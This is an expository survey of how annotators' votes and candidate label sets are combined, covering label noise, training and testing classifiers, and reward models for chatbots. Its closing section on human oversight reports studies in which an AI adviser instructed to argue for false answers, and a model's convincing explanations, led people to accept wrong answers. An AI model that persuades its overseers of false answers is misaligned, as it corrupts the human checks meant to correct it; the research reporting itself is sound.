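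The human data in these comparisons are partly hypothetical because the datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of the annotators who chose the negative label, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. They tried a range of values taken from the judges, whose sets they could observe. For fluency, the values ran from 10% to 53%. They also assumed that nobody who chose the positive label would have accepted the negative one. The toxicity task was an especially hard test because it used comments on which annotators had disagreed. The figures indicate how much the usual method could lose under plausible assumptions, but the loss with real annotators' sets is unknown.

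Their advice depends on what a project can still change:

1. Where possible, specify the task fully, for example by adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to choose it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.
2. Otherwise, collect sets from people and judges, and compare how often each label appears in them.
3. If forced choices already exist, collect both a forced choice and a set for a small sample, then use the sample to estimate the sets behind the rest.
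4. If only forced choices are available, compare the full distributions of answers instead of the winning labels.

A "maybe" option works only if annotators don't also use it when they lack knowledge, so they should have an "I don't know" option too. The small sample in the third recommendation had 100 or 200 pairs of ratings in the experiments (the paper gives both figures) and worked nearly as well as complete sets. For the fourth recommendation, Guerdan and colleagues suggest the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the judge's, which heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives a label many people chose. This measure did nearly as well as their set-based measure until the share of hidden "positive" answers reached about 20% to 30%. However, a caption in their appendix supports the opposite direction, so a project should test both.

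A fully specified task can also require fewer annotators. In a simulation with 50 artificial judges, one rating per item on such a task led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item on a task that was not fully specified. Sets may take more work than single labels when there are many options, because annotators have to consider each one. With only "yes" and "no", sets may be easier, since annotators don't have to choose between two acceptable answers. Sets are also hard to analyse on long scales. Guerdan and colleagues reduced the five-point ratings of summaries to two labels because eight ratings per item were too few to estimate the shares of the 31 possible sets.

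Annotators' carelessness had less effect than forced choices on which artificial judge ranked best, partly because the judges' differences were unrelated to the annotators' mistakes. Carelessness mattered more for estimates of how common a property was, particularly when the mistakes favoured one label.

### Whether a vote should have a winner

Guerdan and colleagues want judges to reproduce the sets of labels that people consider acceptable, so that whoever uses the judge can decide what to do when there are several. For example, a moderator might remove every comment that is toxic on some reasonable reading. This only postpones the choice between labels, since the comment must either stay or go. How to make that choice depends on whether the votes measure a truth or express legitimate differences.

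The case for treating labeling as measurement is strongest when the question is factual. Whether a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine does not depend on how many people think so, and a label that counts mistaken votes in proportion to their number could do harm. Without a true label, it is also meaningless to say that more annotators make a vote more accurate, and a project cannot use test questions to find careless workers. Disagreement is often noise, since even one person may answer the same question differently a few days later. Many apparent differences of opinion also disappear once a project defines its terms. If a project defines a comment as toxic when it insults someone for their religion, annotators who dislike that definition can still apply it correctly.

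Careful people continue to disagree about some items. Researchers who take a view often called perspectivism treat this disagreement as information to keep throughout training and evaluation. If the offence a joke causes depends on who hears it, insisting on one label means calling the minority's answer an error. Reliability weights estimated from the votes make this worse, because they penalise a consistent minority view in the same way as carelessness.

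*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) adds a political argument for using social choice theory, which studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. It points out that a small number of people make most of the important decisions in AI development, including labelling, although many others have a legitimate interest in the results. Social choice theory judges a rule by conditions such as unanimity, participation and proportionality. Unanimity requires that an option everyone prefers beats the alternative, participation requires that nobody does worse by giving their opinion, and proportionality requires that a group with a given share of the people can influence at least that share of the decisions.

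Suppose 60% of annotators find a certain kind of joke harmless, 40% find it toxic, and a project labels 100 such jokes. Full voting labels all 100 harmless, which ignores 40% of the annotators on every joke if the question is one of opinion. A proportional rule would let the smaller group decide about 40 of the labels, and those labels would be wrong if the jokes are in fact harmless. It would also give different labels to nearly identical jokes. Keeping the 60 to 40 distribution for each joke avoids both problems in the data, but a filter that uses the data still needs a threshold.

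The two views also differ on why some votes might count for more than others. If the goal is to measure a truth, more accurate annotators should get more weight. Bachmann and colleagues also question whether everyone should count equally, but their reason is that an AI system may affect some people more than others. By their standard, members of the group that a joke targets might deserve extra weight even if they are no better than anyone else at applying the guidelines.

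Social choice theory is compatible with both positions, and the methods that Bachmann and colleagues consider include epistemic voting, which aims to find a correct answer. Their argument is conceptual and they do not test any labelling procedure, so their paper does not show how much a fairer rule would change the labels.

To find out which view suits its items, a project can give annotators who disagree the missing context and a precise definition, then ask them again separately. If they now agree, the first votes were probably imperfect measurements of one answer. If informed and careful annotators still disagree, choosing a winner is a policy decision that they are not necessarily the right people to make. As Bachmann and colleagues note, the people with a stake in a system are usually not its annotators, and they may want a say in which labels exist, who assigns them and how far to trust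 each source. For example, even a fair count of crowd workers' votes could leave out the people who have to read the comments.

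## Training on voted labels, separate votes or candidate sets

People who collect votes on items with one true label usually want to train a model on the results. Training changes which labelling errors matter, because a model learns from thousands of items at once. It averages out some errors that voting on a single item would not correct, but it learns to reproduce others.

### Random and patterned errors

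Suppose a model has to tell dogs from wolves, and annotators give the wrong label to 20% of photographs at random. In a large group of photographs that look alike and all show dogs, about 80% are labelled "dog". A model that fits these labels gives "dog" a probability of 0.8. Its best guess is therefore "dog", which is right for every photograph in the group, including the mislabelled ones.

More generally, let $\eta$ be the probability that a photograph of a certain kind shows a dog, and let $e$ be the share of labels that annotators flip. The share of "dog" labels is then

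$$(1-e)\,\eta + e\,(1-\eta) = e + (1-2e)\,\eta$$

If $e$ is below one half, this share is above one half exactly when $\eta$ is. With enough data, random flips therefore leave the best guess unchanged, but they pull the model's probabilities towards one half. Anyone who knows $e$ can correct this by subtracting $e$ from the model's probability and dividing by $1-2e$. When $e$ is 0.2, this turns 0.8 back into 1.

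The flips shrink the difference between dogs and wolves in the labels from 1 to $1-2e = 0.6$. As a rough rule, the number of items needed grows with the inverse square of this difference, so the model needs about $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$ times as many items as it would without flips.

Errors that follow a pattern don't average out. If annotators label 70% of huskies in snow as wolves, the model learns that a husky in snow is a wolf, and more such photographs only make it more confident. Annotators may also mistake one class for another but not the reverse. Suppose they label 40% of dogs as wolves but recognise every wolf. The share of "wolf" labels then exceeds one half whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds 1/6, so the model answers "wolf" for some photographs that are almost five times as likely to show a dog as a wolf.

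Voting before training helps only with the random errors. A majority vote among three annotators lowers an error rate of 20% to 10.4%, but it raises the error rate on the huskies in snow from 70% to 78.4%.

### Majority votes or every vote

A project with several votes per item can train on the winning labels or treat every vote as a separate training example. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026; first posted in 2022) compares these methods for tasks with two labels.

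In their basic model, an item is a list of numbers $x$, and its score $\langle\theta^*,x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of those numbers. All annotators share the same hidden weights $\theta^*$. The correct label is +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative, and each annotator independently answers +1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\langle\theta^*,x\rangle}}$$

Annotators split evenly on items with a score of zero and agree more as the score moves away from zero. The direction of $\theta^*$ determines which label is correct for each item, and its length determines how strongly annotators agree. Both training methods fit the same formula, one to the $n$ winning labels and the other to all $n \times l$ votes. When $n$ is large and the scores follow a bell curve, the results depend on the number of annotators $l$ as follows:

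| | Every vote | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, formula correct | falls as $1/l$ | falls as $1/\sqrt{l}$ |
| Variance of the direction, formula wrong | levels off | falls as $1/\sqrt{l}$ |
| Probabilities, formula correct | calibrated | too extreme, increasingly so as $l$ grows |

If the formula is correct, halving the typical error in the direction requires four times as many votes per item when training on every vote, but 16 times as many when training on majority votes.

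The difference arises because a winning label reveals little about how close the vote was. A single annotator is right 73% of the time on an item with a score of 1 and 95% of the time on an item with a score of 3, so separate votes distinguish the two items. A majority of 25 annotators is right at least 99% of the time on both. The winning label remains uncertain only for items with scores within roughly $1/\sqrt{l}$ of zero, which make up about $1/\sqrt{l}$ of all items. Majority voting therefore leaves the $n \times l$ votes only about as informative as $n\sqrt{l}$ separate votes.

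The same effect makes the model's predicted probabilities too extreme. On an item with a score of 0.4, about 60% of annotators choose the correct label, but a majority vote of 25 annotators chooses it about 85% of the time. A model trained on majority votes moves towards predicting 85%. "Calibrated" here means that the predicted probability matches how often a single annotator would choose the label. The 60% is not the chance that the label is correct, because the sign of the score determines the correct label in this setup.

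### When the model of the annotators is wrong

Suppose some annotators click at random, so that agreement never rises above 90%, while the formula predicts that it approaches 100%. On items far from the boundary, the fitted formula then predicts too much agreement. The sample will by chance contain more of these items on one side than another, and the mismatch tilts the learned direction. Collecting more votes on the same items does not correct this, because the sample still contains the same items. Cheng and colleagues show that the variance has the form $A + B/l$, where $l$ is the number of annotators per item, $A$ comes from the wrong formula and $B$ comes from the randomness of the votes, so adding annotators shrinks only the second term.

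Majority votes avoid most of this problem. A large group almost always chooses the correct label, whether 90% or 99% of annotators would choose it individually. The exact level of agreement hardly matters except near the boundary, so the variance continues to fall as $1/\sqrt{l}$.

Even this robust version assumes that annotators are right more often than wrong on every item not exactly on the boundary. It therefore does not cover patterned errors like those on the snowy huskies, which both methods would learn.

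The advantage of training on every vote also depends on how many items are near the boundary. If a large share are, training on majority votes works almost as well. If very few are, training on majority votes can give worse results as annotators are added, because the majority labels separate so cleanly that many boundaries fit them, which leaves little basis for choosing among them.

One way to keep the faster rate is to estimate each annotator's reliability first and then train on every vote using those estimates. Cheng and colleagues prove that this restores the $1/l$ rate if the estimates become accurate as data accumulates. The method requires the individual votes, which they recommend including in datasets because a user can compute the majority label from the votes but can't recover the votes from that label.

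*Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) adds support for voting when the model is too simple. It constructs ranking and classification problems in which linear methods necessarily fail when trained on individual labels, while training on aggregated labels leads to the right answer.

### Tests with real and simulated annotators

Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on three sets of images. The first had 108 photographs of two similar species, the indigo bunting and the blue grosbeak, each with 39 labels from Mechanical Turk workers. They used an existing image model to turn each photograph into 25 numbers, then trained both kinds of classifier on between 1 and 35 labels per photograph. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

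Both classifiers improved with more annotators, but the one trained on every vote was significantly more accurate and better calibrated. Accuracy here meant agreement with annotators' labels on photographs the classifier had not seen. A classifier that repeated a common annotator mistake would be marked correct, so the result doesn't show which method identifies the birds better.

The second test used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small images in ten classes. The researchers turned it into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "cat" or "not cat". More than 80% of the images had unanimous labels, and on the full dataset the two methods performed about equally well. On 441 harder images, where at most 90% of annotators agreed, using every vote again gave better results. The theory predicts a larger advantage on less noisy tasks, so the tie on the full dataset fits it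 poorly. The methods tied because taking the majority discards no information when all the votes on an item agree.

In the third test, the researchers used an image classifier to simulate annotators labelling the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10, and could adjust how reliable these annotators were. Training on every vote gave the lowest error. Training on the probabilities from two reliability-weighting methods, one of them Dawid and Skene's, came second. Training on only the most probable label from each of these methods did worse, and training on majority votes did worst. But the simulated annotators followed exactly the formula that the best method assumed, so the test could not show how much that method's error rises when the formula is wrong.

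### More votes or more items

When the total number of labels is fixed, each extra vote on one item leaves one fewer label for new items. Suppose $n$ items get $l$ votes each. If the formula in Cheng and colleagues' model is correct and training uses every vote, the variance is proportional to $1/(nl)$, so only the total number of votes matters. If training uses only the majority vote for each item, the variance is proportional to $1/(n\sqrt{l})$, which for a fixed total is smallest when each item gets one label.

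New items often cost money too, which can reverse the result. If annotators are right 80% of the time, the rough rule above implies that training on single labels needs about 2.8 times as many items as training on perfect ones. Majority votes of three are right 89.6% of the time, so training on them needs about 1.6 times as many items, but 4.8 times as many labels because each item is labeled three times. Single labels are therefore cheaper if items are free. Three votes per item are cheaper if obtaining an item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label.

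Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared single labels with several votes per item. They randomly flipped known labels in 12 datasets and trained decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple tests. When an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, five votes per item beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

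The rough rule predicts this. Five votes raise label accuracy from 60% to 68%, which makes each item about 3.3 times as useful for training, while the cost per item only doubles.

However, the rule doesn't explain the results when unlabelled items were free. On a dataset of mushrooms with 80% accurate labels, collecting new items worked better than adding votes to the same 50. With 60% accurate labels, adding votes to a fixed set of 100 items worked better than collecting thousands of new ones, probably because decision trees can keep adding tests until they fit individual wrong labels. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) cites later experiments with language models and realistic errors in which labelling more items once each gave better results.

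Sheng and colleagues also found that it matters which items get the extra votes. They started with three labels per item and compared four ways of choosing where to add more, again with labels that were right 60% of the time:

| Which items get more votes | Average accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Those with the fewest votes so far | 73.7% |
| Those whose votes leave the label uncertain | 76.4% |
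| Those about which the trained models are uncertain | 78.8% |
| A combination of both kinds of uncertainty | 79.5% |

Simply choosing the items with the most evenly split votes worked badly in the long run. It used most of the labels on a few contested items and never returned to items on which the first three annotators had all made the same mistake.

More recent studies mostly favour labelling more items over adding labels to each item, though their tasks differ from ordinary labelling. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted how a panel of annotators would label emotions from some of their votes. On one dataset, the first extra vote on an item reduced the prediction error by 0.583 on a logarithmic scale, and the second by 0.221. Spreading votes over all items did better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14. *Training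 Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models on pairs of queries and relevant passages. For a fixed number of pairs, one passage for each of many queries gave better rankings than several passages for each of fewer queries. The extra passages were different answers chosen by a language model, so they could not correct earlier mistakes as repeated votes can.

The best choice can also depend on the size of the budget. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), an accurate label cost one dollar and a weak one ten cents, a ratio comparable to the cost of ten votes against one. Averaged over five two-label tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to 64 dollars, a mixture worked best between 256 and 1,024 dollars, and buying only accurate labels worked best above 1,024 dollars. The model had too few examples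 to learn the task when the budget was small, but label errors became the main limit when it was large.

### Labels for test sets

Dorner and Hardt proved that collecting one label per item is the best way to decide which of two models is more accurate when there are two possible labels and the budget is large. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings with smaller budgets and found no exception.

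Suppose one model is right 81% of the time and another 80%. If the test labels are right with probability $q$ and their errors are unrelated to the models' errors, the expected difference between the two scores is multiplied by $2q-1$. At $q = 0.8$ it falls from 1 point to 0.6. Taking the majority vote of three labels per item raises it to about 0.8 points, an increase of 32%, and the increase is at most 50% for any $q$. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items, with one label each, helps more because it reduces the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

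Single labels can rank the models correctly while giving misleading scores. In this example the two models would score about 68.6% and 68%, because a model that is right loses credit whenever the label is wrong. Anyone who needs the true accuracy has to correct for the labels' error rate. Dorner and Hardt also note that single labels may not be best if unlabelled items are expensive or if label errors favour the worse model.

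Measures that compare the whole distribution of answers need many more annotators per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated annotators and two models from five sets of human labels. One model answered like the annotators and the other was a distorted copy. The table gives the smallest total number of labels that separated the two models at the 5% level, together with the best number per item at that total:

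| Items | Comparing winning labels: total (per item) | Comparing distributions: total (per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive comments | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 labels | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 labels | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For winning labels, one or two annotators per item were best in every case except the tweets with 12 labels. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. They also say that adding items is generally better than adding raters when only the majority label matters, so their advice to use more than ten raters applies mainly to tests that measure the range of opinion.

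The largest numbers in the table should not be taken as recommendations. At 120 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover only about eight comments, and at 240 per item, 250 labels cover a single tweet. So few items were enough because the simulation distorted the worse model's answers to the same degree on every item. A real model may do well on most comments but badly on some kinds, such as sarcastic ones, and a test with eight comments could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other patterns of error or validate the results with newly collected data.

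### Learning directly from candidate sets

A project can also train a model on candidate sets without first choosing a winner for each item. A common method lets the classifier gradually decide which label in each set is most plausible:

1. Give each label in a set $S$ the weight $1/|S|$, as in candidate voting.
2. Train the classifier for a while, counting each label in the set as correct in proportion to its weight.
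3. Replace the weights with the classifier's own probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1 within each set.
4. Continue training with the new weights, and repeat step 3 as the classifier improves.

If $f_j(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $j$, the new weight is

$$w_j = \frac{f_j(x)}{\sum_{k \in S} f_k(x)} \quad \text{for } j \in S$$

Suppose an item has the candidate set {cheetah, leopard} and the classifier gives cheetah a probability of 0.45, jaguar 0.40 and leopard 0.15. The new weights are 0.75 for cheetah and 0.25 for leopard. Jaguar gets no weight because it is not in the set.

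The classifier can learn from other photographs to score cheetah higher. If photographs of similar animals have the sets {cheetah, leopard} and {cheetah, jaguar}, the only label they share is cheetah. The method combines evidence across items, while candidate voting combines it only across annotators for the same item. But if the true label is missing from a set, the method trains the classifier towards a wrong label. An early mistake can also reinforce itself, because the classifier's predictions determine the label weights used in its next training step.

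Wang and colleagues compared 27 algorithms for learning from candidate sets on 11 datasets, including both versions of PLCIFAR10. One version pools the candidate sets for each image, and the other keeps only the largest set, which often omits the true label.

Such comparisons need a way to choose each algorithm's settings. Many earlier studies used a separate set of items with known true labels, although these methods are meant to work without them. Wang and colleagues instead measured the covering rate, the share of held-out items for which the classifier's answer is in the candidate set. This worked well in most cases on the image data. They also found that true labels, when available, are often more useful for training than for choosing settings.

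The table gives the accuracy of selected algorithms on new images, with settings chosen by the covering rate. ResNet and DenseNet are two standard types of neural network for images:

| Algorithm | Pooled sets, ResNet | Largest set, ResNet | Pooled sets, DenseNet | Largest set, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN (2020), the reweighting method above | 86.0% | 75.0% | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| ABS-GCE (2024), another simple method | 74.2% | 75.2% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
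| ABLE (2022), more complicated | 85.9% | 75.5% | 81.4% | 71.7% |
| DIRK (2024), more complicated | 85.9% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 70.5% |
| FREDIS (2023), designed for missing true labels | 85.0% | 74.6% | 81.3% | 71.4% |
| PiCO+ (2024), designed for missing true labels | 60.1% | 61.6% | 57.1% | 62.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that many simple algorithms match or outperform complicated ones that need more computing time and memory. PRODEN had the highest accuracy in the first column and was within 0.6 percentage points of the best in the last two. In the second column, DIRK beat PRODEN by more than 5 points, but it did worse than PRODEN on the same sets with DenseNet, so its advantage depended on the network.

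Methods designed for missing true labels did not reliably help when those labels were missing. On the largest sets, all three of these methods were less accurate than PRODEN with either network. With ResNet, PRODEN was 11 points less accurate when it had only the largest set for each image than when it had the pooled sets. The pooled sets contain more wrong labels but rarely omit the true one, so for PRODEN, omitting the true label reduced accuracy more than adding wrong ones.

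The benchmark doesn't compare these algorithms with training on the winner of a vote. Pooling also discards the number of workers who named each label. If nine workers tick only "cat" and the tenth ticks "cat", "dog" and "deer", the pooled set gives all three labels the same starting weight, whereas candidate voting would give "cat" 9⅓ of the ten votes. A project with several sets per item could train on these vote shares, which would preserve the workers' agreement and their doubts.

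## What voting can and cannot do for human oversight of AI

Developers use human preferences to steer how a chatbot answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a second neural network, called a reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a score. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. The reward model scores far more answers than people see, so a mistake it learns from the annotators can affect all of those answers.

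### From preferences to scores

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, give the usual formula for the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to another answer $y'$:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

If two answers score 3 and 1, the formula predicts that annotators choose the first 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives a high probability to the choices annotators made. Each comparison raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, and the change is larger when the current scores predicted the opposite choice.

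Random mistakes shrink the differences between scores. If 90% of annotators prefer one answer, the scores that fit their choices differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If one label in five then flips at random, the share falls to 74% and the difference falls to about 1.05.

### How often annotators agree

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that made this method widely known. The paper reported that the annotators who supplied the model's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which used 300 questions with two answers each, people agreed nearly 80% of the time and AI annotators more than 90%.

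Agreement is lower on HH-RLHF, a large public collection of conversations in which annotators chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on this dataset and finds that 50 new participants matched its labels only 56% of the time.

Agreement gives a rough idea of accuracy. If each of two people is right with probability $p$ and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. Solving for $p$ gives the last column:

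| Comparison | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's annotators with each other | 73% | 84% |
| People in *TaP* | 80% | 89% |
| AI annotators in *TaP* | 90% | 95% |
| Researchers and annotators, HH-RLHF | 63% | 75% |
| Wu's participants and the HH-RLHF labels | 56% | 67% |

These accuracy estimates are probably too high. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy, and so does a mixture of easy and hard items. The calculation also assumes that every pair has a correct answer. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong, which would mean an accuracy of 61%. It notes that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous questions, so the noise is uneven.

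Weak preferences are less stable than strong ones. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer "much better" chose the same side again 74% of the time, compared with 59% (17 of 29 comparisons) for "slightly better". Participants could also answer "about the same", so the other 12 were not all reversals. The researchers left the slight preferences out of their reward model tests.

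Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal which choices are weak. Wu's 50 participants each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, the next page showed participants the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them why. They objected in only 9% of these 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet. Some participants may have noticed the switch and said nothing, since 40% of them showed some awareness of it at some point.

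### What flipped preferences do to training

Wu also measured how label noise affects a reward model by randomly flipping 10% to 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. With 10% flipped, a small reward model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy stayed above 61% with 30% flipped and fell to chance at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

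The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank sooner, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong, or about 33% for a larger model. The formula above predicts that the gap halves by the time 25% of the labels are wrong for a network that fits the label shares exactly, so the larger model evidently did not fit them exactly.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many individual verdicts change. With 10% of labels flipped, the small model disagreed with the model trained on the original labels on 11% of pairs, and with 30% flipped it disagreed on 20%. Some of these changes would follow any retraining. But the models trained on flipped labels also relied more on superficial features. With 30% of labels flipped, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29.

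To test the effect on a chatbot's answers, Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions, then scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the noise increased and disappeared at 50%, even though the scores from every model trained on noisy labels kept rising. The scoring model was trained on labels from the same annotators, so this test could not detect mistakes that the annotators shared.

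Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar experiment on preferences with seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced some labels with a level drawn at random. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong answer, so fewer labels point the wrong way than the replacement rate suggests:

| Labels replaced | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the wrong answer (approximate increase) | 0% | 11% | 21% | 32% | 43% |
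| Accuracy on RewardBench | 84.3% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 53.2% |
| Accuracy on RM-Bench | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.9% | 59.7% | 45.2% |

RewardBench and RM-Bench are test sets of paired answers. The loss at 25% is no larger than the ordinary variation between training runs. When the researchers instead moved labels by one level, accuracy on RewardBench varied between 80.8% and 84.6% in no clear order. A one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it.

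Both experiments suggest that training tolerates a moderate amount of random noise. Developers can also correct for it if they know the flip rate $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the correction for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label as recorded})-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

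The loss, $\mathcal{L}$, is the quantity that training minimizes. When 20% of labels are flipped ($\varepsilon = 0.2$), the recorded label gets a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label a weight of −0.33. On average, these weights cancel the effect of the flips. According to the guide, most real noise rates are between 5% and 20%, well below the 39% estimated for HH-RLHF.

More data of the same kind also helps, but slowly. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), training on ten times as many preference pairs raised one standard reward model's agreement with held-out labels from 68.8% to 72.1% and another's from 74.5% to 76.6%.

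Systematic errors do much more damage than random ones. Wu flipped every label among the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart. The small model then reversed 40% of the original model's verdicts, twice as many as when the same number of labels were flipped at random. This test is harsher than real confusion, because an annotator who cannot decide is still right about half the time.

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) shows a labeller's pattern of errors passing to a model trained on its labels. It trained two judges on the same 3,592 pairs from the strategy game Freeciv, one using the games' outcomes as labels and the other using the opinions of an AI model, GPT-5.6-sol. The AI labeller agreed with the outcome on 68% of all pairs but only 49% of those the study classed as traps. On new trap pairs, the judge trained on outcomes was right 61% of the time and the judge trained on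 the AI's opinions 39%. The second judge did worse on traps than the AI labeller, as one would expect if training averaged out the labeller's lucky guesses and kept its systematic errors.

### Ties and longer lists

When there are only two answers, an annotator who names both does not change the gap between their vote counts, so candidate voting is in effect ordinary voting with a tie option. It helps because annotators who cannot tell the answers apart no longer have to guess.

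Suppose 40% of annotators recognise the better answer, 10% mistakenly prefer the worse one and 50% cannot tell. If the undecided must choose and toss a coin, a single vote is right 65% of the time and a majority of five is right 76% of the time. If they can declare a tie instead, the same five people are right 84% of the time. Reaching that accuracy with forced votes would take between 9 and 11 annotators. The coin tosses balance out on average, but in a small group they can easily overturn a lead of one or two votes among the annotators who have a preference.

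The benefit of a tie option disappears if undecided annotators' guesses contain information. If they would guess right 60% of the time, five forced votes do as well as five votes with a tie option. A project should therefore find out how accurately its annotators guess when unsure before letting them abstain.

A reward model can also learn from ties. Counting a tie as half a choice in each direction pulls the two scores together, whereas discarding it makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are. Afsharrad and colleagues instead assign the label "about equal or unsure" to a range of score differences around zero, and learn the widths of this range and the ranges for the other preference levels from the data. Their model made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for one trained only on which response won.

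The better model also learned from the strength of each preference, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of ties. Afsharrad and colleagues report that this model's average error, measured by how far the worse answer outscored the better one, was 87% smaller. But reward scores have no fixed unit, and their method deliberately keeps the learned boundaries between levels small, so part of that reduction may only be a change of scale.

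Candidate sets can express more when the list of options is longer. If annotators must choose the main fault in a chatbot's answer from eight types, one may hesitate between "false claim" and "invented source", and another between "invented source" and "outdated information". Only "invented source" is in both sets, so it gets the most votes, as the cheetah did in the two workers' sets. Candidate sets can help in the same way when a moderator is unsure which of a dozen policies a message breaks, but if a message can break two policies at once, the approval rule is a better fit. An annotator torn between ratings of 3 and 4 can tick both, but averaging usually makes better use of the scale.

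### The argument for adding votes

As models improve, their mistakes may become harder to spot. Suppose an annotator who used to recognise the better answer 80% of the time now does so only 60% of the time. According to Condorcet's theorem, a larger group can make up for the loss, and tie options or candidate sets can reduce the number of people needed. Human oversight would then stay reliable even if no individual annotator were. This works only if annotators' mistakes are largely independent, the correct answer remains the most common one, and the votes remain affordable.

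Cost is the easiest of these premises to test. The table shows how many independent annotators a choice between two answers requires for the majority to be right 99% of the time:

| Accuracy of one annotator | 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% | 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators needed | 13 | 31 | about 130 | about 540 | about 13,500 |

If a comparison takes ten minutes at 28 dollars an hour, one verdict costs about 60 dollars when annotators are 80% accurate, about 2,500 dollars when they are 55% accurate, and about 63,000 dollars when they are 51% accurate. A developer could pay 2,500 dollars per item for a few important test items but not for a training set. Training needs less certainty about each item, however, because random errors average out. Cost is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when people are close to guessing or when a single check takes a professional several hours.

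The other two premises are more doubtful, because everyone who judges an answer reads the same text. A wrong but convincing answer can mislead them all in the same way, and then adding annotators soon stops increasing the number of effective votes.

### When people accept the same wrong answer

Persuasive AI advice can produce such a shared error. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer whether or not it was true. After each conversation, they answered the question again and learned the correct answer. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued against the student's first answer to a question they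 had felt unsure about.

In that last conversation, the students adopted the adviser's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that was not significant. When the adviser had been right in the first four conversations, 23 of 24 students accepted its false answer in the fifth. After four wrong answers in a row, 61% of students still adopted its answer, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. A vote among people who had all consulted this adviser would mostly reflect the adviser's opinion.

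Candidate sets would not have revealed the problem. The students' average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after, so few would have had much reason to tick both answers.

These conditions were unusually favourable to the adviser, which was trying to persuade people about questions they found difficult. But the students had feedback that annotators rarely get. In experiments without feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

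Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested mistakes that a model had made without instructions to deceive. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed each of them eight problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement, and what they saw besides the answer depended on their group:

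| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
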